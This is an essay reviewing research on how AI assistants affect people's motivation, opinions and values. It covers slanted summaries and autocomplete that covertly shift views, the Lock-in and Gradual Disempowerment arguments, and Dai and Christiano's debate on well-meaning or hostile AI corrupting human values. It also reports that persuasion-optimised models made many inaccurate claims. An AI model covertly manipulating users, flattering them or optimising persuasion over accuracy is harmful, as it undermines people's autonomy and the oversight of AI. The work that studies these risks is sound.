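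There seems to be no randomised trial that has tracked people's motivation at work over many months. In the closest experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group reported feeling more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Competence and autonomy are two of the needs in self-determination theory, so the result fits the worry that assistants weaken them.

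But neither difference was significant at the end of the two weeks without AI, when both should have been easiest to see. Only 442 people answered the later survey, and more of the one-day group had dropped out. Working hours did not change significantly, but they are a rough measure of effort because many employers fix them.

### When giving up is sensible

An accountant who loses patience with adding columns by hand is responding reasonably to having a calculator. Similarly, a participant in Liu and colleagues' experiments, at home with GPT-5 on another screen, might reasonably have seen little point in multiplying fractions for a flat fee. Maier and colleagues accept that handing work to a tool is not harmful in itself, since it can free attention for something more important. Liu and colleagues reply that children who never master fractions will struggle with algebra. This is a good reason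 to worry about children's schooling, but the participants were adults, many of whom may never need fractions or algebra.

Whether a loss of motivation is a harm depends partly on what the person cares about. The designer loses nothing she values if she gives up formatting invoices, but if she gives up sketching, she spends her evenings in a way that conflicts with her own priorities and may regret it. A loss of motivation is also harder to defend if impatience spreads to other activities. It would be sensible to stop doing sums that a machine does better, but not to become bored with a conversation or a garden because the last task took ten seconds. Wu and colleagues found a first sign of this spread between office tasks, over a short period.

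People can also misjudge which effort is pointless. A student's essay may be worthless to everyone else, but writing it may be how the student works out what to think. If an AI assistant writes the essay, the student loses that benefit and may notice only the effort saved. People who hand moral questions to an assistant run a similar risk if they treat the verdict as all that matters.

### Hints instead of answers

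Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards using AI for hints rather than answers, for example through written guidance, a requirement to take notes or an AI tutor that withheld answers. Later test scores rose by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations in four experiments and did not clearly change in the other two. These experiments are better evidence than the comparison of hint-seekers and answer-seekers, because the learners did not choose their own group. But test scores measure learning, and a pupil can learn more from hints without becoming more willing to tackle the next problem alone.

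*Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) surveyed 330 students and found that 65.6 per cent wanted an AI tutor to give hints so that they could go on thinking, while only 3 per cent wanted it to supply the answer. But many people take the answer when it is available, as most of Liu and colleagues' AI group did. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), written by the developers of a tutoring system for schools, reports that some students coax the answer out of the system and quickly find new ways after each fix. Withholding answers can also discourage weaker learners, according to research that Maier and colleagues cite.

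*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant that required people to start the work themselves. Participants wrote an essay on the four-day working week. In one version, the assistant offered only guidance until the person's draft contained a position and at least one supporting argument, after which it would write text. These participants spent longer writing than people with an ordinary chatbot and said the task took more effort. They then spent less time on a second task, checking passages for errors without AI, so the whole session took no longer. They also sent the assistant more messages, which suggests that the delay had not put them off using it. The study did not test whether they would make the same effort with an ordinary chatbot the next day.

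Maier and colleagues left the assistant's answers available but gave some participants feedback after each problem. The feedback described how much of the work they had handed to the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested what to notice next time, without telling them to use the AI less. It roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer. On the later test, people who received feedback solved about 66 per cent of the problems, while those who had the assistant without feedback solved 60 per cent. The feedback group did as well as people who had practised without AI.

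The researchers also tried awarding 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance, and 1 point for a correct answer after asking for the full solution. People offered points consulted the assistant less often, but they did no better on the test and found the work more effortful than people who received feedback. The points had no cash value, so a larger reward might have worked better, but it might also have taught people to solve fractions for the money, which would not help the designer start sketching again.

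## Small slants repeated across a society

Most of the effects researchers have measured in individuals are modest, and some fade by the next task. But even small effects on individuals can matter to a society in which hundreds of millions of people consult a few AI systems.

Suppose that 10,000 people in a city each ask a friend about a bus strike. Some friends favour the drivers and some favour the company, so their influences largely cancel out. If all 10,000 instead ask the same assistant, and its answers lean slightly towards the drivers, they are all influenced in the same direction. They may ask it about later strikes too. Residents who never use the assistant hear its arguments from colleagues who do, or read them in posts that it helped to write.

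This can only happen if assistants consistently lean in one direction without being instructed to, and if people adopt some of that slant.

### Default summaries of history and news

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested both conditions with two events in American history, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a series of student protests in 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. The researchers randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read summaries of both events, either from Wikipedia or by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of the GPT-4o summaries were the model's default versions, and others were written after the researchers prompted it to use a liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such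 as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| AI, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| AI, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| AI, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations raises the share of people above the old average from 50 to about 56 per cent. That could decide a close vote, but only if everyone read the summaries and the effect lasted. Participants gave their opinions straight after reading, so the experiment did not measure how long the effect lasted. Daniel Karell, the senior author, told AlphaGalileo that the effects were modest but could compound in people who often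 ask chatbots for facts. The experiment did not test such frequent use, because nobody in it read more than two summaries.

The result for the default summaries is also fragile. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default version had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. The groups could have been too small to reveal a small effect on everyone, or the result in the whole sample could have been due to chance. Wikipedia is also not a neutral standard. Karell also told PsyPost that famous events, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, would probably have produced no effect because people already have firm opinions about them.

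AI summaries can inform people better while also changing their opinions. In Karell, Shu and colleagues' *Generating the Past* (2025), people who read AI summaries of history remembered more facts than those who read Wikipedia articles or experts' blog posts. AI summaries don't always add a slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and found that the summaries reduced political bias. This may help people who read only one partisan newspaper, but it could also leave readers of different newspapers with more similar accounts of the news.

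People may see AI summaries in search results without asking for them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), summaries that stressed either benefits or harms shifted people's opinions toward whichever side the summary stressed, and the effect was larger when the summary appeared at the top of the results page. But the researchers chose the slant, so the experiment does not show which way ordinary search summaries lean.

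### Writing assistants with an opinion

An assistant that finishes people's sentences can influence them as they try to express their own views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it was good as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of them said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The assistant that argued against social media had similar effects in the other direction.

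Haste explains some of the effect on the posts, since people who wrote quickly followed the assistant most. But people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also leaned towards its view. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this is because people writing with AI stop searching their memories for ideas and start evaluating the ideas on the screen. They may also fail to notice a slant. Only 30 per cent of people whose assistant contradicted their views noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10 per cent of those whose assistant agreed with them.

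Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first, suggestions favouring standardised school tests moved writers' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30 per cent of writers who accepted none of the suggestions. In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty. Writers moved towards the assistant's positions, while the control group did not.

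These experiments show the short-term effects of a strong slant on opinions about single issues. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, about 86 per cent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. An ordinary assistant would rarely be so one-sided.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some writers about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Warnings have worked better in other studies. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A warning that the model was biased against their own party reduced the correction by 28 per cent, and people argued back more. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified patterns of dark and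 light cells with help from an AI that got one type wrong. In the second phase, people who had been warned misclassified 15 per cent of that type, those who had not been warned misclassified 24 per cent, and those who had worked without AI misclassified 6 per cent.

One possible explanation is that people can count cells for themselves and party loyalty gives them a reason to argue. A writer looking at a plausible half-sentence about fracking may have neither a way to check it nor a reason to argue with it. Even the successful warnings left much of the influence in place. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning also made people more resistant to corrections that most economists would endorse.

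### Effects on people who don't use AI

People who never use chatbots still read what others write with them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals, then gave them AI versions to edit until they reflected the writers' opinions. The writers changed only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63 per cent of the time.

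Readers who did not know AI was involved rated the writer of each version on 100-point scales. Writers came across as more extreme (by 4.5 points), more confident (7.8) and more optimistic (9.6) when they used AI. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but in a follow-up study, warning them about it did not reliably make them edit more or change which version they preferred. Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek shifted readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every scale, so using models from several companies would not cancel out these distortions.

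The AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than the human-written ones did. The difference was 2.9 points for paragraphs in which AI had most changed the impression a writer gave, and it disappeared for those in which AI had changed little. But AI made writers on both sides of each issue more persuasive, so across a whole population these effects would partly offset each other. Debate would become more heated, but the average opinion would not necessarily change.

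### The values that models express by default

Opinions on strikes or fracking are narrower than values. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers required interpretation. A Claude model then labeled every consideration about what is good or important that seemed to guide a reply. It found 3,307 different values, but five were far more common than the rest: helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. These mostly concern how to do a job well, so a user could absorb all five without changing how much they care about status or tradition.

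Claude also tended to mirror its users' values, for example by emphasising authenticity when a user appealed to it. It strongly resisted a user's values in only 3 per cent of conversations, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. Mirroring may entrench each person's values, but it does not push everyone in the same direction.

Claude's values seemed less varied than its users', but the method exaggerates this difference. Huang and colleagues counted values that Claude's answers implied, but counted users' values only when they were stated outright. In more than half of the conversations, users stated no values.

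Other researchers give models questionnaires designed for people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a method that puts 242 items to a model and records the probability it assigns to each possible answer. The results form a profile on Schwartz's ten values, which researchers can compare with human profiles. Rahman and colleagues cite many audits in which commercial models' answers resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. The resemblance persisted when researchers changed the wording, the language or the character the model was playing. But the lottery experiment with ChatGPT showed that a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what a model tells its users.

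### Similar wording and similar values

A Western slant in AI suggestions can affect how people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) studied writers in India and the United States. According to the summary in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), AI suggestions shifted writing towards Western norms, and Indian writers described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms.

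An Indian writer who accepts a bland AI suggestion about Diwali may love the festival as much as before. Readers are affected first, because they learn less about it. The writer's attachment could weaken later, since people's opinions can follow what they have written, but comparing essays cannot show whether this happens. The suggestions could also be more varied. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites research by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of people's essays depended on how varied the model's suggestions were.

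Values can also shift without becoming more alike, and a researcher who looks only for a loss of diversity would miss such a shift. If three people rate success at 2, 3 and 5 on a six-point scale and an assistant raises each rating by 0.4, the average goes up but the differences between them stay the same. The shift towards personal interests that Rahman and colleagues found followed this pattern. Its direction was much the same for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although the researchers had told the models not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. People's advice also kept words and ideas from their own conversations. But their priorities and advice did not become detectably more alike, though a sample of 200 could miss a slight convergence.

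### How a model's views can return to it

Each new model learns partly from people whom earlier models have influenced. This could create a feedback loop:

1. A company trains a model on what people have written and on which answers they prefer.
2. The model's answers lean towards certain views, and some users adopt them.
3. These users write posts and rate new answers in line with their new views. Some of the text they publish comes straight from the model.
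4. The company trains its next model on this material as if it were independent evidence of what people think.

The company then mistakes the first model's influence for human agreement. Users can make a similar mistake by treating the assistant as an independent adviser, even though it learned its views from people like them.

The second step is the easiest to test. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answers 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. But people probably hold their values more firmly than their impressions of faces.

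Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that the whole loop could fix false beliefs in a population. Their mathematical model has N members, one of which is an AI and the rest people. Everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. At each step, each person makes a measurement that is slightly wrong by chance and also consults the AI, which has combined everyone's estimates. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. The group almost certainly settles on a false answer if:

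(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

This happens because each unit of confidence passes from a person to the AI with strength λ₁, then from the AI to N − 1 people with strength λ₂. If more than one unit comes back, confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements only arrive at a steady rate. Early errors soon carry so much weight that later evidence can't correct them. With 100 people, any strengths above 0.1 are enough, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

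For a chatbot with 100 million users, the formula seems to make lock-in nearly inevitable unless the AI gives each user very little weight. If it gives all its users together only as much weight as one person, λ₁ is 1 / (N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means that lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. Their model assumes that people never talk to each other and that the AI has no source of information besides them. It concerns questions with a correct answer, which many questions about values may lack. A similar loop might still make people too confident in whichever moral view happened to lead at the start.

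Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy held an opinion from a Reddit debate, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language. However, the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority, and copies of one model may agree more readily than people do.

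They also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured how varied users' messages were when they touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. They could test three dates on which the site switched to an updated version of a model, and on their main measure the trend turned downwards at each one. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a loss after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

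Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. People may write about fewer subjects after an update because the new model is better at certain tasks and they use it for those. The measure also records which ideas people mention, not what they think of them, so two people who both write about abortion would look similar even if they disagreed completely.

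### Culture that no longer depends on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) places this loop in a broader argument. It compares ideas, customs and values to organisms that compete to spread. Some, such as recipes and methods of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who hold them, while others exploit human weaknesses. But even harmful ideas have needed people to pass them on, and communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail. This has limited how much harm a culture could do to its members.

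AI systems could loosen that limit by creating, choosing and passing on culture themselves. Ideas would then spread partly because AI systems reproduce them easily, whether or not those ideas help people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate the character after a few lines of prompting.

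The example shows that a pattern can travel from one model to another through human culture. People can also stop such a pattern, and companies now usually adjust their products to keep Sydney from appearing. They could stop this one because the character was conspicuous and embarrassing. A slight preference for career success would be harder to spot and might not bother anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture has always shaped what people want, which makes it hard to tell when a culture has stopped serving them. Their argument is about where present trends could lead, and they do not measure how far human influence over culture has already declined.

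### What could keep values diverse

Competition between companies could restore some of the variety that a single assistant would remove. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources* that xAI's automated encyclopedia differs from Wikipedia in its political leaning. Readers who consult both will at least see that the accounts differ. But competition helps less when every company has the same reason to lean one way. Röttger and colleagues think the distortions in AI writing probably arise because companies train models to produce what people like. When they reduced by 55 per cent the AI's tendency to make writers seem extreme, writers preferred the AI version to their own in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent. A company that made this change could lose customers to one that didn't.

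Personalisation could preserve differences between people, since each assistant would learn from its own user. Qiu and colleagues object that it would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their formula, N − 1 is 1 for one person and one AI, so lock-in requires λ₁ × λ₂ to be greater than 1. That takes far more trust than in a large group, but a pair could reach it if the user relies heavily on the assistant and the assistant closely follows the user. A society of such users might remain diverse even as each of them found it harder to change.

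People also resist influence. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. Friends, families and jobs can also pull people back toward their earlier views. These checks protect firm convictions better than views on subjects people have barely considered, such as a strike in 1919.

Print and television also let a few sources reach millions of people, and neither made everyone think alike. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier technologies, including the printing press, only carried culture between people, who still had to create it and pass it on. A slant in a newspaper or broadcast is also easier to challenge, because critics can examine the same words as everyone else. An assistant gives each user a different answer in private, so a critic would need to collect thousands of answers to show a consistent slant.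 Broadcasters did adjust their programmes to suit their audiences, but viewers who wrote in to complain had to choose their own words, whereas users can now ask an assistant to write for them.

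## Why far more capable AI could make the problem worse

Today's assistants shift opinions slightly, and people can still check an answer or ask a friend. In 2018 Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, argued that an AI far more capable than any person could corrupt its users' values while trying to help them, and that AIs acting for rivals could do so deliberately. Stopping deliberate manipulation would not prevent accidental corruption, and an owner could still use a helpful AI to manipulate other people.

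### Judgement outside familiar situations

The argument starts from two weaknesses of machine learning. A system often does badly in situations unlike those it learned from, a problem researchers call distributional shift. It can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has found or designed to fool it. For instance, changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a familiar object. People also formed their values in a limited range of situations, and Dai saw no reason to expect those values to be more reliable than machine learning systems in unfamiliar ones.

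He imagined a player discovering that a game on a very powerful computer has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player switch it off? Does saving the game first make that acceptable, even if the player doesn't plan to resume it? Does it matter if identical creatures live in another copy? Human moral instincts give little guidance, because they formed among people and animals that nobody can save or copy. Leaving the game running forever isn't a safe default either, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

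Dai used to think that human values had something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning persuaded him that people probably judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations, and badly outside it. That is a lot to conclude from an analogy. The game shows that people may not know what to do in a strange situation, but someone who realizes this can wait, whereas a classifier may give a confident wrong answer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated these questions with Dai over several years, agreed that some inputs make people behave badly. He doubted that the comparison added much more, because the possible remedies for people and for software are so different.

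### How a helpful AI could do damage

Dai described several ways in which a well-meaning AI could take people outside the region where they judge well:

- It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, and their values give essentially random answers.
- It could offer options that parts of their motivation can't resist, like far stronger versions of video games and social media.
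- In trying to find out what someone likes most, it could search through so many possibilities that it finds one which exploits a flaw in their judgement.
- Asked for help with a moral question, it could produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

The third possibility doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. If a person's reactions are a slightly unreliable guide to what is good for them, a wider search for whatever provokes the strongest reaction is more likely to find something that isn't good for them.

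Dai acknowledged that people invent addictive products and bad arguments without AI, but he claimed that AI would by default speed up such inventions more than it speeds up the understanding of how to handle them. He also suggested that several approaches to building safe AI would bring the fastest progress on problems whose answers are comparatively easy to verify. Nobody can test a moral argument the way engineers can test whether a new device works.

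The weakest premise of this inference is that AI will stay relatively bad at helping people think about values. Dai himself thought AI might be an opportunity to strengthen moral and philosophical reflection. If it did that as fast as it produced new powers and temptations, the gap he feared would not open.

### Deliberate attacks and simple values

In a world with many AIs, some will serve other people or nobody. An AI's owner could gain by changing what others value, even if the victims lose more. Dai thought attackers would have the easier task. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target professes the new values or has started acting in the attacker's interest, and can train an AI on that measure. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how. Cutting off all outside contact would block manipulation, but it would also stop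 the target's moral development.

Dai believed that people with simple, fixed values would have an advantage. Suppose a man cares only about the glory of his god and is certain he has nothing more to learn about morality. He can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind. His neighbour has many values, is unsure how they fit together and wants to hear good arguments, so she has to let some messages through. Over time he may change her values, but she can't change his.

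However, the man still needs accurate information about the world, and blocking everything that might unsettle his faith could cut off some of it. Christiano pointed out that communities with badly distorted beliefs normally lose out to better-informed ones. The advantage therefore requires an AI that can separate facts from moral influence, or one competent enough to act on the facts for him without telling him.

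Joe Carlsmith later described how simple values could also win without changing anyone's mind, if the people or AIs who hold them gather resources faster. He argued that even if people solve the technical problem of making AI do what they intend, values such as caring about beauty or preventing suffering may lose to "locust-like" ones, which focus on growth and power for their own sake.

### Why obedience does not solve it

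One commenter replied to Dai that an AI aligned with its user would share the user's wish not to be corrupted, and would be clever enough to avoid it. Dai answered that under some designs an AI would take the danger only as seriously as its user does, and many users may give it no thought. Even a worried user would still be at risk, because the AI might face choices it could not settle from what it knew of the user's values, and asking the user could itself influence the answer. An AI that was too cautious would stall or settle for poor options, while one that was not cautious enough would corrupt the person it was trying to protect.

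Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off and helps them to do so. In a related discussion, one participant argued that this would remove many dangers, since people could stop a corrigible system after its first harmful act. But that works only if people can recognise the harm, and they can't if the system has changed the standard they would judge it by. Another participant imagined people who would have cared about animal suffering if they had thought about it, but who asked their AI for permanent bliss first and never considered the question. Although the AI in this story obeys every order, the off switch doesn't help because nobody ever wants to use it.

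Societies that adopted terrible values have sometimes recovered because critics survived, rivals defeated them, or the next generation disagreed. Dai feared that people who had fallen for a bad idea would ask their AIs to lock it in. If those AIs were powerful enough to keep critics and rivals away, an error that would once have lasted a generation could become permanent.

That conclusion assumes that people would not recover their good judgment first. When Christiano and Dai returned to the subject in 2021, Christiano saw little empirical support for widespread permanent decline. Dai replied that nobody can observe the far future, and pointed to how far he thought public argument had already deteriorated. That would be evidence of decline, but not that the decline is permanent. Christiano still called the ability to lock in a poor view one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment.

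The limits of obedience also came up in the discussion of Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with other goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people with AI on their side could use an equivalent one. The group could then gather resources now and decide later how to use them. Dai objected that users make mistakes, and that an AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. Christiano answered that the AI should serve the preferences a user would have on reflection. Such an AI would acquire resources in a flexible form and make sure the user stayed in control of them, rather than start a car company because the user had heard that car companies are profitable.

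This gives people time, but the AI now needs a reliable idea of what the user would think after reflection, and a user whose values have already changed may reach different conclusions. Christiano also acknowledged that any particular process of reflection could fail, for example if the reflecting self turned out to be selfish and opposed to the present self.

### Whether careful reasoning would catch the errors

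A researcher in the original discussion thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. People's quick reactions may be badly wrong in new situations, but people can also reason explicitly and notice that something is odd. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in, while image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from.

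Dai agreed that people with enough time and friendly company might eventually reach the right answer. But he expected them to make many errors on the way, and thought that perhaps only a small minority who reason especially well would ever get there. There may also be adversarial examples for reasoning itself, meaning arguments that seem sound but are not.

Another commenter trusted instinct more than reasoning, since a gut feeling can stop someone whose grand theory requires a massacre. Dai came to see instinct and reasoning as checks on each other, where confusion warns a person that they disagree. The check fails when both err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or when a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other. He cited Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which human persuaders had already overcome this check, and doubted that it would withstand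 a much stronger persuader. The researcher conceded the point on balance. He added that an input that fools one image classifier often fools others with different designs, so a second check may help less than one would hope.

People can be able to recognise the situations in which their values fail and still be harmed, because they often recognise a mistake after acting on it, as victims of fraud do. A later commenter overlooked this in arguing that people are immune if they can recognise these situations and that the problem has no solution if they never can. People need to recognise the mistake while they can still undo the damage, and whether they do depends on how fast the changes come.

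The researcher also suggested leaving the problem for later. If developers make AI safer in step with its abilities, today's limited systems don't require a solution, and more capable ones could help find one. Dai accepted the logic but wanted researchers to at least acknowledge that a problem remained. The plan also depends on someone noticing when a solution is needed, and by then the people who decide may be relying on AI for their judgement.

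### Whether values can be wrong about themselves

An image classifier that calls a cat a lorry is wrong because there is a cat in the picture. One commenter asked what could make a person's values wrong in the same way, if those values are the standard. The commenter also expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, which is different from ranking them at random.

Dai had no formal answer, but he replied that a value someone learned in childhood about familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one produced by a cosmic ray striking the brain. Values that give random results in strange situations seemed to him more like the one produced by the cosmic ray. He partly accepted the point about indifference, suggesting that people apply their values to a mental picture of a situation and can't evaluate the situation at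 all if they fail to form one. But that makes the mental picture another target for manipulation. He suggested that many ineffective charities may succeed because they appeal to a faulty sense of how much good a gift does.

The charity example doesn't require a theory of true values, because the donor wants to help people and has misjudged what helps. But it covers only mistakes about facts. To extend the argument to changes in what someone ultimately cares about, Dai needed either a moral truth that people can miss or some privileged way of extending the values they already have. He thought it too early to rule out moral truth, and objected when Christiano described the task as helping values to evolve as people would prefer. He pointed out that mathematicians want their beliefs about mathematics to be true, not just to change in ways they like. Christiano replied that preferences about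 how to change can be as complex and as easy to get wrong as beliefs about moral truth, so an AI would face much the same task either way. A person can also object to how a change came about, as Ammann does, without settling this dispute.

### Christiano's disagreement about priority

In 2018 Dai estimated that if superhuman AI arrived soon, the risk of catastrophe from well-motivated AI corrupting human values would be more than 20 per cent, comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI. Christiano agreed that the problem was relatively important but judged work on it about ten times less valuable than work on AI's motives. As he reconstructed the case for worry, it requires that human values be very sensitive to new conditions, that AI accelerate harmful change more than it accelerates understanding of how to prevent it, and that better understanding affect what people do. He gave the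 second condition perhaps a 50 per cent chance and thought the third doubtful because most people don't care how their values change. Dai argued instead that if users don't care, the designers of AI have more influence over how values develop, and there are far fewer designers than users to convince.

As a remedy, Christiano proposes separating deliberation from competition. AI systems would earn money, fight off threats and hold resources on people's behalf, while people worked out what they wanted at their own pace. In the most extreme version, someone would reflect in isolation and take control of their resources only when ready. Dai had proposed a similar approach, in which an AI's ultimate goal refers to what idealised people would conclude in a safe and familiar setting, and the AI learns from real people in the meantime.

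Christiano acknowledged that persuasion is the hardest part to separate. People need each other's arguments to think well, but every conversation is also a chance to manipulate. Dai added that competition may have kept human thinking honest, so removing it could let bad habits spread unchecked. Christiano shared some of this worry but still favoured separation.

By 2021 their positions had moved closer. Christiano then thought the potential loss of value from bad human deliberation was comparable in importance to AI alignment and received 10 to 100 times less investment. He guessed that humanity would lose about 10 per cent of the future's potential value to errors that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent to errors that are harder to avoid. Dai thought the total was easily more than half. Neither man derived his numbers from data. The estimates also cover more than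 corruption by AI, so they don't show exactly how far Christiano's view had changed.

### Whether more capable models persuade better

Researchers can test whether models become more persuasive as they become more capable, which is one part of the argument. Simulations in which one model tries to persuade another have given mixed results. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at persuading a small Llama model, especially over several rounds. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found diminishing returns as the persuader grew, in a family of models ranging from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. It also found that mid-sized models were the easiest to persuade, so being able to understand an argument may also make a model more susceptible to it. Neither study shows how people would respond.

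*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports persuasion experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect on a 100-point opinion scale. The average effect was 9.4 points, so doubling it through scale alone would take nearly a millionfold increase in computing power. Among models whose developers used their own methods for the final stage of training, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points in their effect, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

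Training a model to persuade can therefore matter more than making it larger. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's opinion most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the earlier GPT-4o. The result supports Dai's claim that an attacker has a measurable target to train on, though the same method added less than a point to commercial models. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracies may be a by-product of making so many claims.

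*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven commercial models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, conversations with the models raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive.

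Their data give only modest support for this. The second experiment used newer models but assigned arguments differently, so the raw results are not comparable. Both experiments included Grok 4, so the table shows how many percentage points more people each model persuaded than Grok 4 did. The figures are simple averages of the two topics for the first experiment and the researchers' pooled estimates for the second.

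| Company | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: +3.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: +6.9 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: +1.8 | Gemini 3: +2.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: −0.4 | GPT-5: +3.8 |

The newer models from all three companies have a larger lead, but the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain much of it. Persuasiveness also didn't closely track general ability. Grok 4 scored roughly twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a difficult expert exam, yet it came last or second to last on both topics in each experiment. In one case, the instructions mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5 persuaded 20 per cent of people when told simply to persuade, and 11 per cent when told to rely on information.

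Language models are not always more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between the two, and results varied widely between studies. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than expert debaters, but this advantage disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length.

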